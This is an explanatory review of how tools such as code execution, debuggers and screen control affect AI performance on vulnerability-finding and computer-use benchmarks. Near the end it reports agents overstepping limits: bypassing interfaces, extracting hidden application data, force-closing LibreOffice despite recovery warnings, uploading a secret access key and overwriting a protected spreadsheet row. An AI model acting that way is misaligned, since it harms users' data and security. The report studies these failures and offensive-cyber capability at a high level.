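A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit to make it do something its developers never intended, such as reveal a password. Finding one takes many of the same skills as software repair, and the evidence on tools is limited in a similar way, because researchers rarely test a strong model without tools under good conditions. The few experiments that remove code execution suggest that it helps a great deal. In one from 2026, removing it cut an agent system's success rate from 59% to 18%. When every system can run code, changing the scaffold usually affects results less than changing the model. Tools are not always necessary, though. In 2025 a researcher used a model that only wrote text to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

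### A guess that the program can confirm

Someone reading a program's code to find flaws might guess that the program mishandles a certain kind of file. Checking this by reading means following the file's contents through every function that processes them, while running the program on a test file takes seconds. If the program crashes, the guess was at least partly right, and if it doesn't, the output may show where the reasoning went wrong.

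This works especially well for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory meant for it. Programmers can build a program with a sanitizer, an add-on that stops the program with a detailed report as soon as such an error occurs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used sanitizers to grade 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in 188 software projects. In each task, a model gets the code from before the fix, typically several hundred thousand lines, and a short description of the flaw. It has to trigger the flaw by writing an input that crashes this version but not the fixed one.

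A reliable crash check also makes repeated attempts more useful. A program can pick a successful attempt out of 20 without anyone reading the rest, so a pass@20 score describes what a user would get. When a model answers a mathematics problem 20 times, there is no such check, and choosing an answer requires something like a majority vote.

But many vulnerabilities don't cause a crash. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberGym-E2E* that logic errors and website flaws don't trigger a sanitizer. Most of the results below concern memory errors, where running code probably helps most.

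### Project Naptime

In June 2024 Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an agent called Naptime. It had four tools:

- a code browser that shows a function and the places that use it
- a Python interpreter for calculations and for building test inputs
- a debugger that runs the program and shows its state at chosen points
- a reporter that submits a result, which another program then checks

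They tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta that uses small, artificially generated programs. In Meta's version, a model got a whole source file and had to return one input in a fixed format. It could not run anything, and the prompt did not allow it to write out its reasoning. Meta's researchers concluded that models were far from doing well.

Glazunov and Brand reported improvements of "up to 20x". The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests, where a program writes more data into a space than it can hold, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a set called "advanced memory corruption". Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit. The researchers also reran Meta's prompt themselves, which allows a comparison with equal numbers of attempts:

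| Test | Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
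| Memory corruption | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

### What else changed besides the tools

The 20-fold figure divides a score from repeated attempts by a score from one attempt. With one attempt each, GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score rose 35-fold, from 0.02 to 0.71. With 20 attempts each, it rose fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00. The ratio varies this much because the baseline is close to zero. The difference is more stable, at 69 points with one attempt and 80 with 20 (counting a score of 1.00 as 100 points), so repeated attempts do not explain the gain on these tests. More attempts with Meta's prompt could not have closed the gap either, because every success with that prompt earned only half marks, for an input of about the right length.

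The prompts also differed, with Meta's barring reasoning and Naptime's encouraging it. This difference alone could have a large effect. In software repair, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 23 points when Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason. Glazunov and Brand did not test a model that could reason at length but had no tools, so their result measures the combined effect of tools, reasoning and an agent loop of up to 16 steps.

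The wording of the prompt also mattered. Naptime's prompt for the buffer-overflow tests, like Meta's, did not say that the program contained a vulnerability. Adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts.

On the memory-corruption tests, a change in the success check explains part of the rise. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 with one attempt and Meta's prompt. Building the test programs with a sanitizer doubled its score to 0.32 without giving it any tools, presumably because some inputs had caused errors without a visible crash. Twenty attempts raised the score to 0.42, and Naptime raised it to 0.76. Of the total rise of 60 points, 16 came from the check, 10 from repeated attempts and 34 from the combination of tools, reasoning and the loop. The headline figure of 0.24 is not GPT-4 Turbo's score but probably the best score of another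 model in Meta's study, which would make the jump to 0.76 partly a comparison of two models.

The researchers also found and removed an easy crash that the test designers had not intended. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, both with 20 attempts. This reduced the gain from Naptime from 34 points to 23.

With a single attempt, Naptime hardly helped on memory corruption. GPT-4 Turbo gained 4 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 2. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would pursue several ideas within one run, but they found this very inefficient, so the agent needed many separate runs to cover them. Twenty attempts with Naptime can take 320 steps, while each attempt with Meta's prompt is a single answer. Doubling the limit to 32 steps per attempt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76.

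GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from tools on the buffer-overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of skill before it can use tools, because it has to request code, write a working script, run the program and report the result without making a mistake.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

The test programs in CyberSecEval 2 are short, and each contains a flaw. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, was a joint project with Google DeepMind that looked for flaws in real software. In October 2024 it found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

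Google Project Zero published parts of the run, which show how execution helped. The agent, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, started from a recent change to SQLite and looked for related mistakes. Its first test failed because the test needed a component missing from that build. The agent read the error message, looked for a replacement in the code and wrote a new test. Its account of the suspected flaw was vague at first but became precise once it had the crash report.

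One success doesn't establish a success rate, and the team did not publish a run without tools for comparison. It also compared Big Sleep with fuzzing, an older method that runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and involves no language model. A general fuzzer failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, but the team thought that a fuzzer designed for that program would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as Big Sleep. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) later counted more than 70 vulnerabilities on Big Sleep's public list.

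### A Linux flaw found without tools

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3, with no agent or tools, to find a zero-day (a vulnerability that the software's developers don't yet know about). He had already found another flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. To test o3 on that flaw, he sent it the relevant code 100 times and asked for vulnerabilities.

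With about 3,300 lines of code in the prompt, o3 found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and made 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. With about 12,000 lines, o3 found it once in 100 runs, but among the other reports Heelan noticed a similar flaw that he had not known about. That flaw depends on the timing of two simultaneous connections, and o3 found it by reading the code.

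A text-only system can therefore find a serious vulnerability in real software. Sorting the reports was the hard part, since Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, or around 50 useless reports for each real one. If a model finds a flaw in 1% of independent runs, 100 runs will find it at least once about 63% of the time, but without a test nobody knows which report is right. An agent that must produce a crash before it reports a flaw would discard most of the false reports automatically. This check might be harder for a flaw that depends on timing, because a single test run can miss it.

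Heelan also did work that an agent would otherwise have to do. He chose the code, told o3 which kind of flaw to look for and explained how the software was organized. His experiment had no version with tools, so it doesn't show how much they would have added.

### Removing tools from an agent

Ablations come closer to measuring what tools add. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) tests a multi-agent system with its parts removed one at a time. On Cybench, a set of 40 security competition challenges, the complete system succeeded on 59.1%. Its success rate fell by 41.6 points, to 17.5%, without feedback from execution, and by 11.6 points without the code browser. Removing execution feedback caused the largest loss on every benchmark in the study.

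The drop on Cybench may be as large as it is partly because some competition challenges require interacting with a running program. Without execution, the system may have had no way to finish them, however well it reasoned. The reduced system also kept its planning, memory and security documents, so 17.5% is not the score of a plain text-only system.

A different experiment added tools to agents that could already run code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) covers commercial programs whose source code is not public, which contained 64 known vulnerable functions. The study compared two commercial agents and its own agent, SLYP, with and without a set of optional tools:

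| Agent | Model | Found without the tools | Found with them | False reports without | False reports with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 62 | 17 | 4 |
| SLYP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 64 | 10 | 4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 64 | 5 | 7 |
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 62 | 64 | 6 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code found 13 more flaws with the tools and made 13 fewer false reports. GPT-5.4 in Codex found only three more, but that brought it to all 64, so it could not have gained more. The figures come from each agent's strongest run on each program, so they probably overstate how well every set-up performs.

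Specialized commands do not guarantee a better result. EnIGMA, a security agent based on the design of SWE-agent, has commands for opening files, starting a debugger and translating compiled programs back into readable code. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) compared it with two other scaffolds on ten CyberGym tasks, running all three with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. EnIGMA and an agent designed for Cybench each triggered a crash in five tasks, while OpenCode, a general coding agent, triggered one in all ten. OpenCode also cost the least, at $8.58 for the whole set, compared with $21.06 for EnIGMA and $49.34 for the Cybench agent.

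All three agents worked in environments with the same debugger and analysis programs installed, so OpenCode could use them through an ordinary shell. Lu and Chen suspect that EnIGMA and the Cybench agent lost useful information because they cut off the older part of their history. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers ten tasks with one run each. It also does not isolate the effect of EnIGMA's interactive commands, since the scaffolds differ in many other ways.

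### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

Most evaluations since 2025 give every system a shell and vary the scaffold or the model. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four agents (OpenHands, Codex, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent), which had similar success rates but often solved different tasks. At least one of the four succeeded on 18.4% of tasks, nearly double the best single agent's rate. Running a second scaffold alongside the first can therefore help, even when the second does no better alone.

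Eleven models run in the same scaffold, OpenHands, differed far more in how many tasks they solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9%, while three models specially trained for software repair each solved 2.0% or less. More reasoning also helped GPT-5, which solved 7.7% of a 300-task subset with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, using the same tools.

CyberGym-E2E gives a model only the project, with no description of the flaw. The model has to find a vulnerability, trigger it and repair it without breaking the existing tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the 615 tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the agents read code. OpenHands often loads whole files, while Claude Code searches for the relevant lines, which leaves more of a limited budget for the rest of the work.

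The budget had a larger effect than the scaffold. In the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 37.9% of a larger set of 920 tasks with a limit of $10 per task and 62.6% without it, a difference of 24.7 points. The limit restricted Opus more than cheaper models because $10 buys fewer Opus tokens. GPT-5.4, in Codex, completed 65.9% within the limit.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests what a model can do with a known vulnerability. Its 41 tasks come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given the flaw and its official fix, so the scores do not measure its ability to find vulnerabilities. Success has five levels, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the model's choice. Lee and Brumley gave nine models the same six tools in a plain scaffold, then tried a version with automatic reminders, and also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex.

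| Test | Same model, another scaffold | Another model, same scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1: similar in four agents | In OpenHands: from 2.0% or less to 17.9% |
| CyberGym-E2E | Sonnet 4.5: 5.4% to 10.6% | In Claude Code: 10.6% (Sonnet 4.5) to 19.2% (Opus 4.5) |
| ExploitBench, middle level | GPT-5.5: 13 to 20 of 41 | In the plain scaffold: 13 (GPT-5.5) to 35 (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, highest level | GPT-5.5: 0 to 1 of 41 | In the plain scaffold: 0 (GPT-5.5) to 18 (Mythos Preview) |

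Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that was not publicly available when Lee and Brumley tested it. Its lead at the highest level is much larger than any gain Codex gave GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 reached the middle level on seven more tasks with Codex and on nine more with reminders. Codex also cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. It made little difference only at the highest level, which GPT-5.5 could barely reach.

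Reminders did not help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 tasks to 8 at the middle level, perhaps partly because technical failures that ended runs early became about three times as common. Mythos Preview fell from 18 to 16 at the highest level. An evaluator who used only one scaffold could therefore overestimate one model and underestimate another.

A scaffold can also increase token use without a matching gain in accuracy. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell if a known vulnerability in a software component affects the project that uses it. GPT-5.5 did better in Codex than in OpenCode but used more than twice as many tokens per case. GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well in both but used roughly four times as many tokens in Codex.

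None of these scaffold comparisons includes a model without tools, and those that swap agents change many things at once. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) notes that earlier work on vulnerability discovery doesn't isolate how much each part of a scaffold contributes or show whether that contribution depends on the model.

### Growth from one model to the next

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI progress in cybersecurity with a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon for 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that two later models, Claude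 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

The Institute also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with no active defense. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a long series of steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

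This growth doesn't measure the gain from tools, because every model on the chart worked in an agent scaffold. AISI keeps the scaffold simple and limits each task in the time-horizon test to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In the range experiments, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

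## How well do models now operate a computer, and what does that trend measure?

On the best-known test of computer control, the top score rose from 12% in 2024 to 90% in July 2026, compared with 72% for human testers. On longer office work, the best models still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished. As in AISI's cyber tests, every model tested has the tool being studied. Neither figure therefore measures what computer control adds to a model, since nearly all the tasks are impossible without it. Researchers can compare different ways of operating the same computer, and adding code or ready-made functions has raised scores by about 1 to 14 points.

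### From a screenshot to a score

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, built 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. In one task the model finds a presentation open and has to duplicate its last two slides. A run has five stages:

1. A configuration file starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), loads the files and opens the programs.
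2. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. It can add an accessibility tree, which lists the windows, buttons and fields on the screen as text.
3. The model writes a line of Python such as `pyautogui.click(300, 540)`, and the virtual machine performs it as a mouse click.
4. The scaffold sends a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.
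5. A script written for that task inspects the final state. For instance, it checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser or whether a saved table is correct.

The script checks only the final state, so any series of actions that produces the right one earns the point. The median task took people two minutes and, according to Epoch AI, needs at least six actions. One six-action task is to fill an image's background layer with green.

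About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and a model earns the point by recognizing this. A model that declared every task impossible would score about 8% without operating the computer. The best model in 2024 scored 12.24%, with a limit of 15 steps. The human testers, who were college students, completed 72.36%.

### From 12% to 90%

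By 2025, websites used in OSWorld tasks had changed or begun to block automated visitors, and some scoring scripts rejected correct solutions. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months working through some 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, released the corrected version in July 2025. The best system at the time, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%.

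Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results since then. The table shows Anthropic models that had only the screen, mouse and keyboard and were limited to 100 steps.

| Model | Date of result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
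| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

Agent S3 was the first system to pass the human figure, scoring 72.6% in December 2025 by making ten attempts at each task. Single models with screen control alone passed it in April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and the specialized model Holo3 scored 80.4%. The highest score, 90.2%, is from an agent by the company Intelligence Indeed that could also run code.

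A model that scores above 72% isn't necessarily better than a careful person. The human score comes from the 2024 tasks, before the corrections, and Epoch AI assumes that ambiguous instructions, broken tasks and low motivation all lowered the testers' scores. Epoch AI also found that XLANG Lab had edited about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 release, and that about another 10% of tasks depend on live websites. Corrections that make unfair tasks solvable raise later scores even if the models haven't improved.

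Scores of 86% and 90% may also be close to the real maximum, which would hide differences between the newest models. Epoch AI judged about 10% of the corrected tasks to have serious errors, some of which make a task too hard and some too easy. One script requires a noon pickup time that isn't in the instruction, while another accepts any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level, even to an unreadable 10%.

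### What the rising score measures

Like the flight booking in the first section, tasks that change a file or a setting have no fair text-only baseline. The rise from 12% to 90% therefore shows that models and the software around them have improved, but it doesn't compare performance with and without computer control.

Some of the rise comes from allowing more steps. In the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The 20-point gain from 15 to 100 steps is about as large as the improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 100 steps. OpenAI's o3 rose from 9.1% with 15 steps to 23.0% with 100. The 2024 result of 12.24% used a 15-step limit, so comparing it with a 2026 score exaggerates how much the models have improved.

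The scaffold also affects scores. With 100 steps, o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% in the framework Agent S2.5. Neither setup had a separate way to run code. Such frameworks commonly pair a general model that plans with a specialized model that locates the target on the screen. Xie and colleagues had already found that 2024 models struggled to predict exact coordinates. On its own, o3 seems to have chosen the right action far more often than it clicked in the right place.

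A model can also score higher on OSWorld by getting better at programming, without getting better at using a screen. Epoch AI found that a model can complete about 15% of the tasks in a terminal alone, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in a further 30%. One task is to fill each blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. This takes many clicks by hand, but a short Python program can do it without any. Even a model without a code tool can open a terminal window on the virtual desktop and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages this way to complete a spreadsheet task.

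### Adding functions or code to the screen

A fair comparison is possible when every version of the agent can operate the computer and only some have an extra tool. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave models 158 ready-made functions, such as creating a spreadsheet tab or installing a code editor extension. At every step the model could call a function or use the mouse and keyboard. They ran each set-up three times on 361 tasks, which they sorted by hand into 250 for which some function would save effort and 111 for which none would. The table shows the results with a 50-step limit and gives differences in points.

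| Model | Screen only | Screen and functions | Difference | Difference on the 250 tasks | Difference on the 111 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 | 18.2 | –0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
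| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 | –0.6 | 3.9 |

The functions helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly on tasks suited to the functions. Both models were poor at operating a screen. When Agent S2.5 supplied a second model to do the pointing, the same functions added 2.4 points to o3's score instead of 12.4, which suggests that functions mainly make up for weak screen control. Qwen2.5-VL was just as poor at operating a screen but gained almost nothing, so a model also needs some skill at choosing and calling functions.

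The smaller gains are less certain. Qwen3-VL improved as much on the tasks where no function saves effort as on the others. Jia and colleagues suggest that some functions still made those tasks easier or helped the model rule out bad approaches, but chance or a change in the prompt could also explain the improvement. When they shuffled the order of the function descriptions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its score with 15 steps rose by 2.2 points, nearly as much as Agent S2.5 gained from the functions.

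The set of functions may also suit the benchmark unusually well. Jia and colleagues had o3 write programs that solved OSWorld tasks, turned the 72 successful ones into functions, and combined them with 192 existing functions. Reviewers then removed duplicates and any function that fitted only one task, but some of the remaining functions still came from solutions to OSWorld tasks. A company's own software would rarely come with functions so well matched to the work.

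The official OSWorld-Verified results show which systems had a separate way to run code. The best system with code leads the best without it by 4.2 points, 90.2% to 86.0%, but they are different systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 allows a closer comparison. It scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in the Pointer Agent framework with code, though the 9.4-point difference reflects both the framework and the code.

The framework can make a large difference to a model's score. With Claude Opus 4.5, UiPath's agent scored 67.1% without code, while three frameworks with code scored 66.0%, 74.5% and 76.3% under the same step limit. Code probably helps on a test where so much can be done with scripts, but the spread among those three frameworks is larger than the average difference code seems to make.

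### OSWorld 2.0 and the last unfinished step

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a much harder benchmark than the original OSWorld. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the amounts among receipts, matching them with bank records, and copying employee details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by another language model.

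The evaluator checks an average of 27 points in the final state of each task, which allows two kinds of score. Full completion, also called binary accuracy, counts only tasks in which every check passes. The partial score gives credit for each check. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them as formulas, where s is a task's score between 0 and 1 and N is the number of tasks:

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

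Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

Partial scores can be much higher than full-completion rates. If each task had 27 checks and an agent independently passed each check 95% of the time, its partial score would be 95%, but it would finish only about 25% of its tasks. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. On the tasks it did not finish, it earned about 43% of the credit on average. The partial score is better for comparing models because it includes progress on tasks that none of them can finish. Full completion is more relevant to someone who wants a claim submitted correctly.

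Scores have risen since, though the conditions differ. The later results in the table come from Steel.dev, which collects published scores, and from the *OSWorld 2.0* page of Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark.

| Model | Source of the result | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
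| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, first entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, second entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, only the 82 tasks that run offline | – | 72.6% |

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice at maximum effort without explaining the difference. The two entries are 12.9 points apart in full completion, more than the gap between the lower one and Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark also had a second release in August with revised tasks and grading, and Steel.dev warns against mixing the two releases. Testing only the offline tasks seems to affect scores less, since Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.6% in Anthropic's runs and 70.2% on the offline tasks in OpenAI's table. Full completion has probably risen from about a fifth to between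 30% and 45%, and better models are the likely main cause.

### One action at a time or several

OSWorld 2.0 has no text-only baseline either, but it varies how models send their actions. In the single setting, the model requests one action, such as a click, and receives a new screenshot. In the batched setting, it can request several actions at once.

| Model | Setting | Full completion | Partial score | Actions per task | Steps per task | Cost per task |
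|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | 318 | $36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | 161 | $34 |

Batching roughly halved the number of steps, while the models took about twice as many actions or more. The full completion rate rose by 2.1 and 4.3 percentage points, or about two and five tasks out of 108. Either gain could be due to chance, and Claude Opus 4.7's partial score did not rise.

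Batching also distorts comparisons under a tight step limit. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports that with 150 steps, GPT-5.5, which always batches actions, got a partial score of 46.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 with single actions got 20.3%. With 500 steps, they scored 49.5% and 49.1%.

Models also chose for themselves whether to use the screen or code. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to other software, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between these methods and the screen. This comparison can't show which style is better, because the models also differ in skill.

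One task shows the risk of each style. The agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook with a protected row. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote that row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed one person's approval in another application.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a shell to the mouse and keyboard, whereas the official baselines mostly rely on screen actions. Comparing their scores would mix the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the tools. An evaluator could measure the shell's contribution by running the same model with and without it.

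### Lost constraints, hidden facts and skipped checks

OSWorld 2.0 reports, from a review of the models' runs, that clicking and writing code were rarely the main problem. Agents more often lost track of what the task required. In the purchasing task, a chat message changes a rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the supplier. Agents often kept following the old rule. Others dropped conditions from the original instruction, such as a required file name.

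Models scored lowest when they had to recover or keep track of facts missing from the instruction. In the expense task, an agent could find the right details early and still enter them wrongly hundreds of steps later, because it had kept them only in its compressed notes. Weaker agents also submitted a visa application without financial evidence, although they could have asked the user for it.

Many agents then submitted their work without checking it. They filed the expense claim with wrong fields or missing documents, and sometimes noticed a problem but did not fix it. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing errors. The researchers therefore expect better self-checking to improve results more than additional steps would.

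These errors have more chances to accumulate in longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But even among tasks that people can do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. One reason is timing. On a hotel booking page, a moving pop-up has moved away by the time the model clicks on it, while a person can close it easily.

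Agents that got stuck often resorted to forceful workarounds. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the user interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another uploaded a project, along with a secret access key, to a code-hosting site. The benchmark reports such side effects separately from the completion score, so an agent can do damage and still get full marks.

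## When do tools fail to help, or make results worse?

On long office tasks, agents failed mostly because they lost track of what they had to do, which another tool would not have solved. In other settings, tools add nothing or lower the score. GPT-4.1-mini answered 91% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly by writing alone and 77% with a calculator. Six models together answered 98% of some simple questions correctly, but only 63.5% when they also had a tool that the questions didn't need. Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may avoid some of the losses.

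### Tasks with little to compute

A code interpreter can only take over the part of a task that a program can do, and in some professional work that part is small. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 questions from 182 professionals in law and finance, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate, or how to allocate capital spending when interest rates jump. The researchers designed the questions so that a model can answer them by reasoning alone.

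For each question, an expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria with weights from –10 to 10, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets. An answer loses points, for instance, if it discusses a section of the US tax code irrelevant to the case. The table shows scores out of 100 on the harder half of the questions.

| Field | Model | No tools | Web search | Web search and code interpreter | Added by the interpreter |
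|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | o3 | 33.6 | 34.7 | 34.2 | –0.5 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 38.1 | –0.1 |
| Finance | Grok 4 Fast | 31.4 | 33.3 | 32.5 | –0.8 |
| Law | o3 | 35.2 | 39.8 | 40.0 | 0.2 |
| Law | GPT-5 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 0.0 |
| Law | Grok 4 Fast | 32.5 | 37.4 | 37.7 | 0.3 |

The interpreter changed every score by less than a point. The paper names Grok 4 in finance as the one case where code helped, but its figures show a fall from 33.3 to 32.5. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small mean little. No model had the interpreter without web search. Code alone might have helped a little if search supplied some of the same results.

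Web search sometimes lowered scores on PRBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 26.6 to 20.7 in finance and from 29.7 to 25.5 in law. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to models relying too much on outside sources instead of giving a coherent answer. The most common failures on the benchmark are wrong judgments, incomplete reasoning and conclusions whose basis the reader can't follow, and running code corrects none of these.

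*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses only problems with exact answers that a program can find. Its software generates new problems of 44 types, from adding up a list to solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers by calculation. The table shows scores without tools and with code execution.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4% to 95.8% | 61.6% to 76.4% | 50.3% to 67.2% |
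| GPT-5-mini | 91.7% to 94.8% | 64.4% to 74.2% | 41.4% to 62.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.3% to 71.8% | 33.6% to 52.7% | 22.3% to 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4% to 88.2% | 58.7% to 68.8% | 42.1% to 56.4% |

Code added 3 to 14 points on the easy problems and 14 to 26 on the hard ones. The Tower of Hanoi, one of the hard tasks, shows why. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Seven disks take 2⁷ – 1 = 127 moves. In a seven-disk case, Srivastava and colleagues found that an ordinary model first went wrong at move 23 and a reasoning model at move 89. A short program makes no such slip:

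```python
def move(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, goal, start)

move(7, "A", "B", "C")
```

The researchers also tested tools task by task and reported improvements of 15% to 55% from code execution, compared with 0.3% from web search, which can't find the answer to a problem that a program has just generated.

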